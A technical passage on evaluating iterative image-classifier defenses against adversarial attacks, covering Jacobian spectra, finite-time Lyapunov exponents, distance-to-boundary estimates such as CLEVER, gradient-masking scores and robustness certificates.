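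A third test compares the two modes of automatic differentiation. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the loop, forward mode computes $Jv$ and backpropagation computes $J^\top u$, and for any vectors $u$ and $v$

$$u \cdot (Jv) = (J^\top u) \cdot v .$$

In double precision, the two sides should match to many digits. A mismatch usually means an error in a hand-written backward rule, such as one that solves the backward equation of an equilibrium model. A match is weaker evidence than a successful finite-difference test, because explicitly detaching a value in PyTorch blocks both forward and reverse mode, so the two sides can match even when the gradient is wrong.

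The next check is to count the entries of the input gradient that are exactly zero, once for the cross-entropy loss and once for the margin. If only the cross-entropy gradient is full of zeros, the loss is the cause, and rescaling or the C&W loss should fix it. If both gradients are full of zeros, the cause may be underflow inside the loop or a missing path from the image to the output. The count does not detect a gradient that is wrong but nonzero, as in the example with a margin of 20.

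AutoAttack does part of this automatically. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, since September 2021 it has checked for cases where its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, and one of these checks flags zero gradients. AutoAttack prints warnings but still reports an accuracy. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) calls AutoAttack's warning about randomised defenses easy to miss, so an evaluator should search the log for warnings before quoting the result.

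If the defense uses an adaptive solver, the last check is to attack copies of the defense that use fixed steps. The first copy repeats, as constants, the steps that the solver takes on the clean image. This copy is an ordinary loop, so finite differences can verify its gradient without the jumps that occur where the solver adds a step. The second copy runs the same weights with many small fixed steps, and it is worth attacking if its clean predictions match the original's. Adversarial images from either copy count only if they also fool the original defense with its adaptive solver.

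A defense can pass all of these checks and still mislead PGD. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models that had no JPEG step and no component that should make gradients vanish. Sanity checks had already ruled out numerical anomalies.

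## Measuring the Jacobian spectrum of the loop

Once the computed gradient has passed its checks, the next step is to find out why it is small. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the image, taken through the whole loop. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ of $J$ belongs to a direction $v_i$ in the image, and a small step along $v_i$ moves the final state $\sigma_i$ times as far along a direction $u_i$. The input gradient is then

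$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\big(u_i \cdot \nabla\ell(x_K)\big)\, v_i .$$

The sum can be small because the classifier's loss is flat, because every $\sigma_i$ is small, or because the classifier's gradient lies along directions $u_i$ for which $\sigma_i$ is close to zero. The singular values and their directions distinguish these cases, which cannot be told apart from the length of the input gradient alone.

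For a CIFAR-10 image, $J$ has 9.4 million entries, and 3,072 backward passes compute all of them. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 22.7 billion entries, which take up 91 gigabytes in single precision. The methods below avoid forming $J$ by using only its products with vectors.

### Products with the Jacobian

Forward-mode differentiation carries a direction $v$ through the loop along with the state. Each pass updates the state with $g_k$ and multiplies the direction by $J_k$, so the loop ends with the Jacobian-vector product $Jv$. This adds roughly as much computation as one more forward pass through the whole loop and doesn't require storing any intermediate states.

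Backpropagation computes the vector-Jacobian product $J^\top u$ for any vector $u$ in the space of the final state, using one forward pass that stores the states and one backward pass. Each additional $u$ requires only another backward pass, because the stored states can be reused.

These products work for any loop, including one that receives the image at every pass. As with finite differences, a random defense must use the same random draws for every product. If the loop contains a non-differentiable step such as rounding, the products are those of the smooth approximation that the software differentiates.

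### The largest singular value

Power iteration starts with a random direction $v$ of length 1. It computes $Jv$, multiplies the result by $J^\top$, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of $v$ along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, so $v$ turns toward the direction with the largest singular value. The estimate of $\sigma_1$ is the length of $Jv$. Each round takes one forward-mode pass and one backward pass.

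Power iteration can converge quickly on long loops. If one pass stretches its two leading directions by 1 and 0.95, and the directions stay the same across passes, then 50 passes stretch them by 1 and 0.08. One round of power iteration on the whole loop then shrinks the component along the second direction, relative to the first, by a factor of about 170. When many singular values lie close together, as they would along a manifold of natural images, the estimated direction converges slowly. The estimate of the largest singular value is still good, because any mixture of the leading directions is stretched by nearly the same amount.

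For a unit vector $v$, the length of $Jv$ never exceeds $\sigma_1$, so stopping the estimate too early makes a loop look more contractive than it is. An evaluator should therefore start from several random directions and continue until the estimate stops rising.

### The top few, and the total

Counting the directions that survive requires several singular values. To find the top $k$, a randomised method multiplies $J$ by $k$ random vectors and a few spare ones, say 10, and computes an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the results. Multiplying each column of $Q$ by $J^\top$ gives the rows of the small matrix $Q^\top J$, and an ordinary routine computes its singular values. With $k = 20$ this takes 30 forward-mode and 30 backward passes, and the hardware can run each set in parallel. If the spectrum falls slowly, a further round of both products improves the accuracy but requires the same number of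 passes again.

The Lanczos method gets more information from each product. It applies $J^\top J$ repeatedly to one starting vector, keeps all the resulting vectors, and finds the best estimates of the singular values within the space they span. Each step needs one product with $J$ and one with $J^\top$, but the steps must run in sequence, and the software must repeatedly correct the stored vectors to keep them perpendicular despite rounding errors.

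The squared Frobenius norm combines all the singular values, since $\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. If the entries of a random probe vector $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of $\|Jv\|^2$ is $\|J\|_F^2$. For one normally distributed probe, the typical relative error of this estimate is $\sqrt{2\sum\sigma_i^4}\,/\sum\sigma_i^2$, or about $\sqrt{2/r}$ when $r$ equal singular values dominate. Averaging ten probes reduces the error in the squared norm to about 8% when $r = 30$ and about 45% when $r = 1$.

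Dividing $\|J\|_F^2$ by $\sigma_1^2$ gives an effective number of surviving directions. If a loop on CIFAR-10 images keeps 30 directions at full strength and erases the other 3,042, random noise reaches the classifier at about a tenth of its original length, since $\sqrt{30/3072} \approx 0.099$. But an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the 30 surviving directions, and it will reach the classifier at full length. Good accuracy on noisy images is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

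### Repeated QR for long products

Small singular values are hard to recover from a long product because rounding error from the large ones can exceed them. For example, the two-pixel blur multiplies brightness changes by 0.8 and contrast changes by 0.2. After about 14 passes, the two columns of the product are identical in single precision, so the computed matrix has only one nonzero singular value. After 50 passes, the true ratio between the two singular values is $4^{50}$, about $10^{30}$, which is too large for the 16 digits of double precision to resolve.

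*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) gives the same reason for not computing the long product directly. In *Gradient Flossing*, Engelken (2023) found that in recurrent networks, which update a hidden state at every time step, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value grew exponentially with the number of steps. He needed 256-bit numbers to check this directly.

The standard remedy is to separate the directions again before they merge. The procedure starts with $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 as the columns of a matrix $Q$. It multiplies $Q$ by the Jacobian of the next pass, then factors the result into a new orthonormal $Q$ and an upper triangular $R$ with positive diagonal entries. It keeps a running total for each diagonal entry of $R$, adding the entry's logarithm at each pass so that the total doesn't underflow. It then discards $R$ and repeats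 with the new $Q$.

Engelken, Wolf and Abbott explain in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) that $Q$ describes how the directions rotate, the diagonal of $R$ describes how they stretch or shrink, and the other entries of $R$ describe how they shear. The loop can run more than one pass between factorings, as long as the columns stay distinct. Each factoring takes a number of operations proportional to $nk^2$, which is trivial for 30 directions but about 29 billion for all 3,072.

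The totals match the logarithms of the singular values only in the limit of a long run, and a defense loop is short. For the blur, starting from the two pixel directions, the first total corresponds to $0.8^K/\sqrt2$ and the second to $\sqrt2 \times 0.2^K$, however large $K$ is. These errors arise because the starting directions are not the singular directions of the loop. Running the procedure backwards for the blur, starting from the final $Q$ and multiplying by the transposed Jacobians from last to first, gives totals that correspond almost exactly to $0.8^K$ and $0.2^K$. In general, the evaluator alternates forward and backward runs until the totals stop changing.

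Engelken and colleagues discard the first part of the run because they want to describe the state the network settles into. An evaluator needs to keep it, because the early passes act on the image that the attacker submits. In the flow with two attractors, all the expansion happens in those passes.

Repeated QR applies directly to loops that read the image only at the start. If a loop reads the image at every pass, its state Jacobians describe only how the final state depends on the starting state, so the evaluator should instead use Jacobian-vector products through the whole computation.

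The table gives the costs beyond one ordinary forward pass. Each counted pass runs through all $K$ passes of the loop.

| Measurement | Forward-mode passes | Backward passes | Example for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Jacobian | 0 | $n$ | 3,072 backward |
| Largest singular value, $m$ rounds | $m$ | $m$ | 20 of each |
| Top $k$, randomised, $p$ spare vectors | $k+p$ | $k+p$ | 30 of each |
| Top few, Lanczos, $m$ steps | $m$ | $m$ | 40 of each |
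| Frobenius norm, $m$ probes | $m$ | 0 | 10 forward |
| Repeated QR, $k$ directions | $k$ | 0 | 30 forward |
| Repeated QR with one backward correction | $k$ | $k$ | 30 of each |

It is worth running each program first on the two-pixel maps, where the right answers are known.

### One pass against the whole loop

Measuring the Jacobian of a single pass takes less compute than measuring the Jacobian of the whole loop, and the product of the largest singular values of all the passes is an upper bound on the loop's largest singular value. The bound can be very loose. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, point out that it is exact only when the dominant directions of successive layers align, which they generally do not.

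Suppose the odd passes of a loop multiply the first pixel by 0.2 and leave the second unchanged, while the even passes do the reverse. The largest singular value of every pass is 1, so multiplying these values gives a bound of 1 after 50 passes. But the loop has multiplied each pixel by $0.2^{25}$, about $3 \times 10^{-18}$.

Eigenvalues mislead in the opposite direction, as the earlier matrix with both eigenvalues at 0.8 showed. The reason is easier to see in a loop that repeats the map

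$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. Its eigenvectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.4)$, are only 22 degrees apart. The perturbation $(0, 1)$ equals 2.5 times the first eigenvector minus 2.5 times the second, two long vectors that nearly cancel. Each pass shrinks both, but it shrinks the second much faster, so the cancellation fails and the perturbation grows. After $K$ passes it is $\big(2.5(0.9^K - 0.5^K),\; 0.5^K\big)$, which reaches a length of 1.5 at the third pass. Numerical analysts call this non-normal growth, because it requires eigenvectors that are not perpendicular.

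| Passes | Largest eigenvalue of the loop | Largest singular value of the loop | Product of the per-pass singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.68 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 28.7 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.0139 | 19 million |

Only the third column shows the most an attacker can gain from a small perturbation. A purifier that stopped after three passes of this map would amplify the worst perturbation by 68%, although, judging by the eigenvalues, it would shrink every perturbation by at least 27%.

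*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compares the Jacobian of a single step with the accumulated product over a whole run in a simulation of Ant, a legged robot controlled by a neural network. With randomly initialised weights, many eigenvalues of the single-step Jacobian exceeded 1 in magnitude, and both the largest eigenvalue of the product and the gradient grew exponentially. With the same weights multiplied by 0.01, many single-step eigenvalues were close to 1 and the product hardly grew.

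Metz and colleagues conclude that the product is well behaved when all eigenvalues of the step Jacobian are below 1 in size. For a constant Jacobian this is true in the long run, though the table shows what can happen first. If the Jacobian changes from pass to pass, it need not be true at all. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

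have no eigenvalue other than zero, yet a loop that alternates them can double a perturbation at every pass. Diffusion purifiers use a different map at each noise level, so the eigenvalues of their individual steps prove nothing about the whole.

### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

A singular value of $10^{-5}$ means something different after 5 passes than after 500. Dividing its logarithm by the number of passes removes this dependence:

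$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{K}\ln\sigma_i, \qquad \sigma_i = e^{K\lambda_i}.$$

This is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Negative values mean shrinking and positive values mean stretching, on average over the run. The blur has exponents of −0.22 and −1.61 for any number of passes. Uncorrected QR shifts them by $0.35/K$ after $K$ passes, which is negligible after 50 passes but turns −0.22 into −0.29 after five.

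*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) divides the logarithm of each singular value by the number of layers, whereas *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) divides it by the running time of a differential equation. For a solver with steps of 0.1, the second convention gives values ten times larger. Software that starts from the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$, which are the squares of the singular values, also has to halve the logarithm. One formula in Kuehn and Wöhrer's paper omits this factor of one half, although their main definition is correct.

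The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit as the run becomes infinitely long, and this limit removes the part that is useful for judging a defense, the dependence on the distance to the boundary. The flow $dx/dt = x - x^3$ has its boundary at zero. For a starting point $x$ away from zero, the derivative of the state at time $t$ with respect to $x$ is about $e^{-2t}/x^3$, so the exponent is about $-2 - 3\ln|x|/t$. At time 10 this is −1.10 for a start at 0.05 and −1.79 for a start at 0.5. At time 100 it is −1.91 and −1.98, and in the limit it is −2 for every start except zero.

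*On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) computes exponents over 100 time steps for each of 10 input sequences and reports the mean spectrum. The mean is useful for studying the network as a whole, but it can hide a defense's failures at the few inputs near a decision boundary. An evaluator should therefore keep the spectrum of each image separate.

### Reading a spectrum

The most useful plot shows the exponents in decreasing order for one image at two loop lengths, say $K$ and $2K$ passes. If all the exponents are about equal and negative, the loop shrinks perturbations at about the same rate in every direction. The gradient then falls with every added pass, but this shrinking alone is no reason to expect that the decision boundary has moved away from the image.

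If some exponents are close to zero and the rest are strongly negative, the loop keeps some directions and erases others. Doubling the number of passes barely changes the singular values of the kept directions and squares those of the erased ones. Exponents slightly below zero also matter, because their effect builds up over many passes. The evaluator should then compute how much of the classifier's gradient lies along the kept directions $u_i$. If that share is large, the loop preserves most of the gradient an attacker would use.

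An image deep inside an attractor's basin can produce the same spectrum as uniform shrinking, with every singular value near zero. The two cases differ only near the basin's edge, so the evaluator has to move the image toward the edge to tell them apart. In the flow with two attractors, the exponent at time 10 is 1 at the edge and −1.10 at a distance of 0.05 from it.

### Along a line to another class

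Take a test image $x$ and an image $x'$ that the defense assigns to another class, and evaluate the defense at $x + s(x'-x)$ for values of $s$ from 0 to 1. Four curves are worth plotting against $s$:

- the margin of the whole defense
- the length of the margin's gradient, on a logarithmic scale
- the largest two finite-time Lyapunov exponents
- the distance between the final state and the final state at $s = 0$.

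In a loop with separate basins, the margin and the final state barely change along most of the line and then jump, and the largest exponent peaks at the jump. In a loop that shrinks uniformly, the largest exponent stays level while the margin falls steadily through zero. A loop that keeps some directions shows a similar pattern, except that the final state moves a substantial distance.

Evenly spaced points can miss the peak in the derivative. On the line from 0.5 to −0.5 in the two-attractor flow, 100 evenly spaced points come no closer to zero than 0.005, where the derivative is 0.016, while at zero it is 22,026. The evaluator can solve this by bisection, which starts from two neighbouring points with different labels, tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the label change. Each halving takes one forward pass, and twenty locate the change to within a millionth of the starting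 interval. The evaluator can then add closely spaced points around it.

A straight line between two photographs passes through blends that look like neither, so it may cross a decision boundary that has little to do with small attacks. Measuring along the path of a successful attack as well would be useful. Plotting the same curves for the classifier without the loop would also help, since the peak may not come from the loop.

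### When do ridges mark the boundary?

Peaks in the largest exponent can form ridges across the input space. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, tested whether such ridges follow decision boundaries. Their data were 40,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circular boundary. They used 90% of the points to train fully connected networks of various widths and depths with the smooth tanh activation. All the networks they report reached at least 98% accuracy.

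In narrow, deep networks, ridges of large positive exponents lined up with the boundary, and in the deepest ones the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge. The ridges faded as the networks became wider. Storm and colleagues explain that in the limit of infinite width the largest singular value no longer depends on the input. A wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer alone can separate the classes. To test this, they froze random weights in two hidden layers and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the width grew, though training every layer still gave a lower error.

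They also trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on the MNIST handwritten digits. The largest exponent was small or negative at the centres of the digit clusters. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and ten networks of the same design disagreed more about them. Along an attack that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent started small, rose near the boundary and fell again. This is only indirect evidence of where the ridge lies in the 784-dimensional pixel space, but it matches what the line plot should show for a basin.

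Kuehn and Wöhrer studied a neural differential equation solved with 100 steps of Euler's method, which is closer to a looping defense than a feed-forward network, whose weights change from layer to layer. They trained two models on 4,000 points of the two-moons data, two interlocking crescents in a plane. One model repeated the same map at every step, and the other switched between five maps. In both, a ridge of the largest exponent followed the shape of the decision boundary. The match was inexact because the exponent covered the loop but not the final linear layer, which also helps set the boundary.

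The smaller exponent was positive on the ridge of the first model, so the loop stretched every direction there, but it was negative on the ridge of the second. An evaluator therefore can't assume that only one direction expands at a boundary.

Kuehn and Wöhrer then added a penalty on large exponents to the training loss. When the penalty covered the whole run, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the predictions stayed nearly the same because the final layer adjusted to compensate. Smaller exponents in an image defense would likewise not by themselves show that the boundary had moved. When the penalty covered only the first part of the run, the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary widened. They describe this as improved robustness but report no attack results. A wider band reduces the confidence of mistakes near the boundary, but not necessarily their number.

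Panahi and colleagues explain mathematically when a ridge should appear. They assume two equally common classes whose points scatter around two centres with the same normal distribution in every direction, and a classifier that has learned the exact class probabilities. Let $r$ be the signed distance from the boundary and $p$ the predicted probability of one class. Then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha r}}, \qquad \|\nabla p\| = \alpha\,p(1-p),$$

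where $\alpha$ is the distance between the centres divided by the variance. The sensitivity is greatest at $p = 0.5$, exactly on the boundary, and the most sensitive direction is perpendicular to it. A small network trained on 20,000 points came close to this prediction, with a peak of 0.507 against the exact 0.5.

The ridge depends on which output the evaluator measures. If the network was trained with cross-entropy, its raw score under the same assumptions is $\alpha r$, which has constant slope and no ridge. Training the raw score to match labels of −1 and 1 by squared error gives the raw score a ridge too, although the boundary is the same. An evaluator who measures sensitivity at the probabilities will find a ridge even when the classifier is linear and there is no loop, so the curves above use the margin and the final state.

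With three classes whose centres form an equilateral triangle, the most sensitive direction remains perpendicular to the boundary between any two of them. Where the two leading classes each have a probability above about 0.379, sensitivity falls as the input moves away from the boundary in either direction. Closer to the point where all three classes meet, it rises instead.

Some of the stretching measured at a hidden state may also not affect the classifier's output. In an example by Panahi and colleagues, the hidden state is $(\tanh x_1,\, \tanh(2x_1 - 2))$ and the classifier uses only the first coordinate, so the boundary is at $x_1 = 0$. The largest singular value is 1.01 there and 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, where the label does not change. This may explain cases where a loop's largest exponent peaks but the margin keeps its sign.

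Panahi and colleagues also trained a network on the two-moons data to concentrate its stretching at the boundary. Afterwards, 6 of 4,813 test points had more stretching than the nearest boundary point, compared with 924 after continued ordinary training, while accuracy stayed at about 97%. The median straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18, which they present as better robustness. But their training also penalised changes to the network's original scores to keep the boundary in place, so much of the rise probably comes from smaller derivatives away from the boundary. They report no attacks to test this.

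## From gradient norm to distance from the decision boundary

Suppose every one of the 3,072 entries in the margin's gradient at a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01. Moving each colour value by $r$ in whichever direction lowers the margin then reduces it by about $30.7r$. If the margin is 0.5, the label changes at about $r = 0.016$, about half the usual limit of 8/255. If the margin is 2, the label changes at about $r = 0.065$, about twice the limit. The gradient has the same size in both cases, so an evaluator who knows only that size cannot tell whether the label changes within the limit.

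### The first-order estimate

Let $M(x)$ be the margin. Near $x$, the straight-line approximation is $M(x+\delta) \approx M(x) + \nabla M(x)\cdot\delta$. If the attacker can change each colour value by at most $r$, the most harmful perturbation uses the full $r$ everywhere, with the sign opposite to the gradient's. It lowers the margin by $r$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Setting the result to zero and solving for $r$ gives the estimated distance, and the same argument works for any $p$-norm limit on the perturbation:

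$$\hat r_p(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\|\nabla M(x)\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

The gradient norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. If the limit is per pixel, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the denominator is the gradient's Euclidean length. Dividing by the Euclidean length when the limit is per pixel can overstate the distance on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 55.

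With more than two classes, the evaluator should compute the estimate against each rival class and keep the smallest. A rival that trails by 1 with a gradient of length 1 has an estimated distance of 1, but a rival that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 10 has an estimated distance of 0.2. For CIFAR-10, this takes nine backward passes per image.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the margin and its gradient equally, so the distance estimate, which is their ratio, does not change. This is why the loop that shrinks everything toward a point on the boundary kept its ratio of 0.02 after 50 passes, though the margin and gradient had both fallen by a factor of 70,000. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss does change with the scale of the scores. In the earlier example with logits $20 + 3x$ and $x$, the label changes at exactly $x = -10$, and the margin of 20 at $x = 0$ divided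 by its slope of 2 gives the correct distance of 10. The slope of the loss at $x = 0$ is about 0.000000004, because the classifier is confident.

The invariance holds only for multiplication by a constant. Suppose the same example used the difference between the two class probabilities instead of the difference between the logits. The probability difference is zero at the same input, so the boundary has not moved, but at $x = 0$ it is almost exactly 1 and its slope is 0.000000008. The estimated distance becomes about 120 million. A loop that settles on attractors also squashes its input, which flattens the margin without moving the boundary.

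### Inside a basin

In the flow with two attractors, the input 0.05 has an estimated distance of about 61,000 from the decision boundary, but its true distance is 0.05. The margin falls from 1 to 0 over that 0.05, so its average slope is 20, more than a million times the slope at the input. Nearly all of the fall happens in and around a ridge about 0.0025 wide, where the derivative exceeds 1.

An estimate this large is easy to reject because every image with values between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 per pixel of a uniformly grey image. The defended classifier gives that grey image one label, so any image it assigns to another class is at most 0.5 per pixel from the decision boundary. If the estimates for such images are far above 0.5, the margin is flat near them and the estimates contain almost no information about the boundary.

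A small estimate is more useful. If the estimated distance is 0.005 and the perturbation limit is 0.031, PGD on the margin should normally succeed, and an evaluator should investigate if it does not.

### Sampling the steepest slope

The estimate fails because it uses the slope at one point. Using the steepest slope anywhere within the attacker's reach instead would give a safe distance, because the margin cannot fall faster than that. This slope is the margin's local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change in the region. For a smooth function, it equals the largest dual norm of the gradient there.

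Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates the margin's Lipschitz constant near an image. For each rival class, CLEVER draws 1,024 random points from a ball of radius $R$ around the image, computes the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times. Extreme value theory models the maxima of large samples of a bounded quantity with a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit. CLEVER fits this distribution to the 500 maxima and uses that limit as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at $R$, which was 5 in the experiments.

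Each score takes 512,000 gradient computations per rival class. Weng and colleagues present the score as an estimated lower bound on the distance, and their results mostly agree. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 0.072 in Euclidean distance, and the adversarial examples found by the C&W attack were 0.195 away on average. But on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the attack found adversarial examples closer than the score for 25% of the images when it aimed at the least likely class. The score was therefore too high on those images, even without any defense.

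Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, measured the error directly by computing exact constants for small networks with an integer-programming solver. This took about 69 seconds on average for a network that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low on that network, which makes the distance 59% too large. Taking the largest gradient norm at random points gave an estimate 42% too low, so CLEVER's extrapolation recovered little of the shortfall. On a synthetic dataset, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high.

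### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to replace. He puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The function rounds each input value to one of, say, 255 levels, which hardly affects the classifier. Its derivative is zero except at the jumps, and random points almost never land on a jump. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero and gives the fragile network a high robustness score.

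CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, and narrowing the ramps makes the probability of sampling a point on one arbitrarily small. He adds that rounding turns every function on a digital computer into a staircase, and that saturated units can have gradients that round to zero. CLEVER gives no warning in either case. Goodfellow also notes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites this argument and concludes that CLEVER has a soundness problem.

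For CLEVER to miss the ramps on images, they have to be extremely narrow. Goodfellow's illustration uses ramps a fifth as wide as the steps, so a random point near a CIFAR-10 image would have about 600 of its 3,072 values on a ramp, and CLEVER would measure a steep gradient every time. To keep all 512,000 samples off the ramps, the ramps would have to cover less than about a billionth of each step. The argument is correct in principle, but a looping defense can have a steep region that CLEVER misses without such a contrived design.

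Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax function, so softmax saturation cannot mask the gradient. It also samples many points across the ball, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the image. It computes derivatives by backpropagation, not finite differences, so rounding of the output does not by itself produce a zero derivative. For steps with no useful derivative, they use BPDA, which runs the defense forward but replaces the step's derivative with that of a simpler map, here the identity.

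They tested BPDA on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using 100 images and two transformations, reducing the colour depth to 3 bits and JPEG compression. Against the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with the reduced depth and 0.115 with JPEG, so the transformations no longer inflated the score. Weng and colleagues qualify their claim with the words "unless backpropagation fails".

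Most of this reply does not carry over to a loop with attractors. The flattening happens inside the loop, so the scores before softmax are already flat. BPDA with the identity assumes that the defense returns roughly the image it received. The two-attractor flow instead sends 0.05 to 1, where the margin and the substitute slope are both 1, so the estimated distance is 1 when the true distance is 0.05. For the loop that pulls points toward a line, BPDA underestimates the distance. It restores the classifier's slope off the line, which the loop has removed, and so puts the input $(1, 0)$ about 0.1 from the boundary when the true distance after 50 passes is 1.

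### A narrow ridge among 3,072 pixels

The remaining part of the reply is to sample random points across the ball, which works in one dimension. For an input of 0.02 and a limit of 0.031, the whole ridge is within reach, and about 4% of random points land on it.

Now suppose a CIFAR-10 defense computes one number $u$ from the image, applies the two-attractor flow to it, and classifies by the sign of the result. Let $u$ be a weighted sum of all 3,072 colour values, with weights of equal size and a Euclidean length of 1. An attack can move an image from $u = 0.5$ to the boundary by changing every value by about 0.009, less than a third of the limit, in the direction that lowers $u$, since $0.009 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.5$.

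Random changes mostly cancel. If every value changes by a random amount of up to 0.031, $u$ typically moves by about 0.018, so the boundary is 28 standard deviations away, too far for any practical number of samples to reach. CLEVER would sample only tiny gradients and return its maximum score of 0.031, more than three times the true distance.

Changing the radius does not fix this. In a Euclidean ball of radius 5, the chance that any of the 512,000 points lands on the ridge is roughly 1 in 900. If every colour value may instead differ by up to 5, about 180 of the points land on it, though almost none is a valid image. CLEVER would then measure a slope of about 22,000 in $u$, and its score would fall below a millionth, at least 9,000 times too small. The goodness-of-fit test that Weng and colleagues ran on the maxima would not reveal the first two failures, because the samples away from the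 ridge can follow the expected distribution perfectly.

Sampling can therefore help when the masked region is a small patch around the image, but not when the flat region fills almost the whole ball, as the basin of an attractor can. Finding the ridge then takes a directed search, such as bisection toward an image with another label.

### Scores for gradient masking

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tried to measure gradient masking instead of distance from the decision boundary. He wanted a metric that takes little compute and shows how strongly a network masks its gradients, much as validation accuracy shows overfitting. He tested five candidates on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and the rest with various defenses.

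The first candidate is the average length of the loss gradient. The second is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation from FGSM, an attack that takes one full-size gradient-sign step, and the perturbation from PGD. The third, PGD collinearity, is the same cosine between successive PGD perturbations, so it falls when the attack keeps changing direction. The fourth measures how badly a linear approximation predicts the scores. The last compares the direction of the gradient at the image with its direction at a nearby boundary point found by another attack, DeepFool.

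Gomes used the gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under a stronger attack as a reference for masking. The two cosine measures of the attack's direction tracked this gap best, and the DeepFool measure tracked it worst. The table shows four of his networks, all attacked at 8/255.

| Training | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient length | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.068 | 0.06 |
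| On FGSM examples at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.742 | 0.07 |
| On PGD examples at 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.020 | 0.72 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.021 | 0.48 |

Feature Scatter, a published defense, masks gradients and training on PGD examples does not, but the two methods produce gradients of almost the same length. The cosine distinguishes these two methods but does not distinguish the ordinary network from the one trained on FGSM examples, so a low value does not show that a defense caused the problem. Gomes notes that the values also depend on the network's architecture, so each architecture needs a robust reference model, and that the measures are based on intuition and experiments, without a theory.

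These measures suit looping defenses poorly. Gomes treats a long gradient as the warning sign, because the networks in his study masked their gradients with sharp local bumps. A loop that shrinks its gradient would pass this check. In the one-dimensional flow, FGSM and PGD move in the same direction at every step, so both cosines are a perfect 1, although the distance estimate is wrong by a factor of a million. The cosines also assume that PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation. If an incorrect gradient sends both attacks in the same wrong direction, the cosines will still be high. A low cosine is therefore a reason to look further, but a high one does not rule out a problem in a loop.

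### What a certificate requires

A proof of robustness needs an upper bound on the slope at every point of the ball. Suppose that $\|\nabla M\|_q \le L$ at all points within distance $r$ of $x$. By the mean value theorem, some point on the segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$ satisfies the first equality below, and Hölder's inequality gives the rest:

$$M(x+\delta) = M(x) + \nabla M(x + s\delta)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; M(x) - L\,\|\delta\|_p .$$

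No perturbation smaller than both $r$ and $M(x)/L$ can change the label. The ratio $M(x)/L$ is the first-order estimate with the gradient norm at $x$ replaced by a bound over the whole ball. CLEVER uses the same inequality but estimates $L$, so its result is not a proven bound.

A contraction factor enters this formula through $L$ and can also enter through $M$. The table shows the formula applied to two of the earlier linear loops. The last column uses a common shortcut, replacing $L$ with the product of the loop's largest singular value and the length of the classifier's gradient.

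| Loop and input | Margin | $L$ | Certified distance | Certified distance, product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, input (0.52, 0.5) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50 uniform passes toward (0.5, 0.5) | 0.00000029 | 0.000014 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
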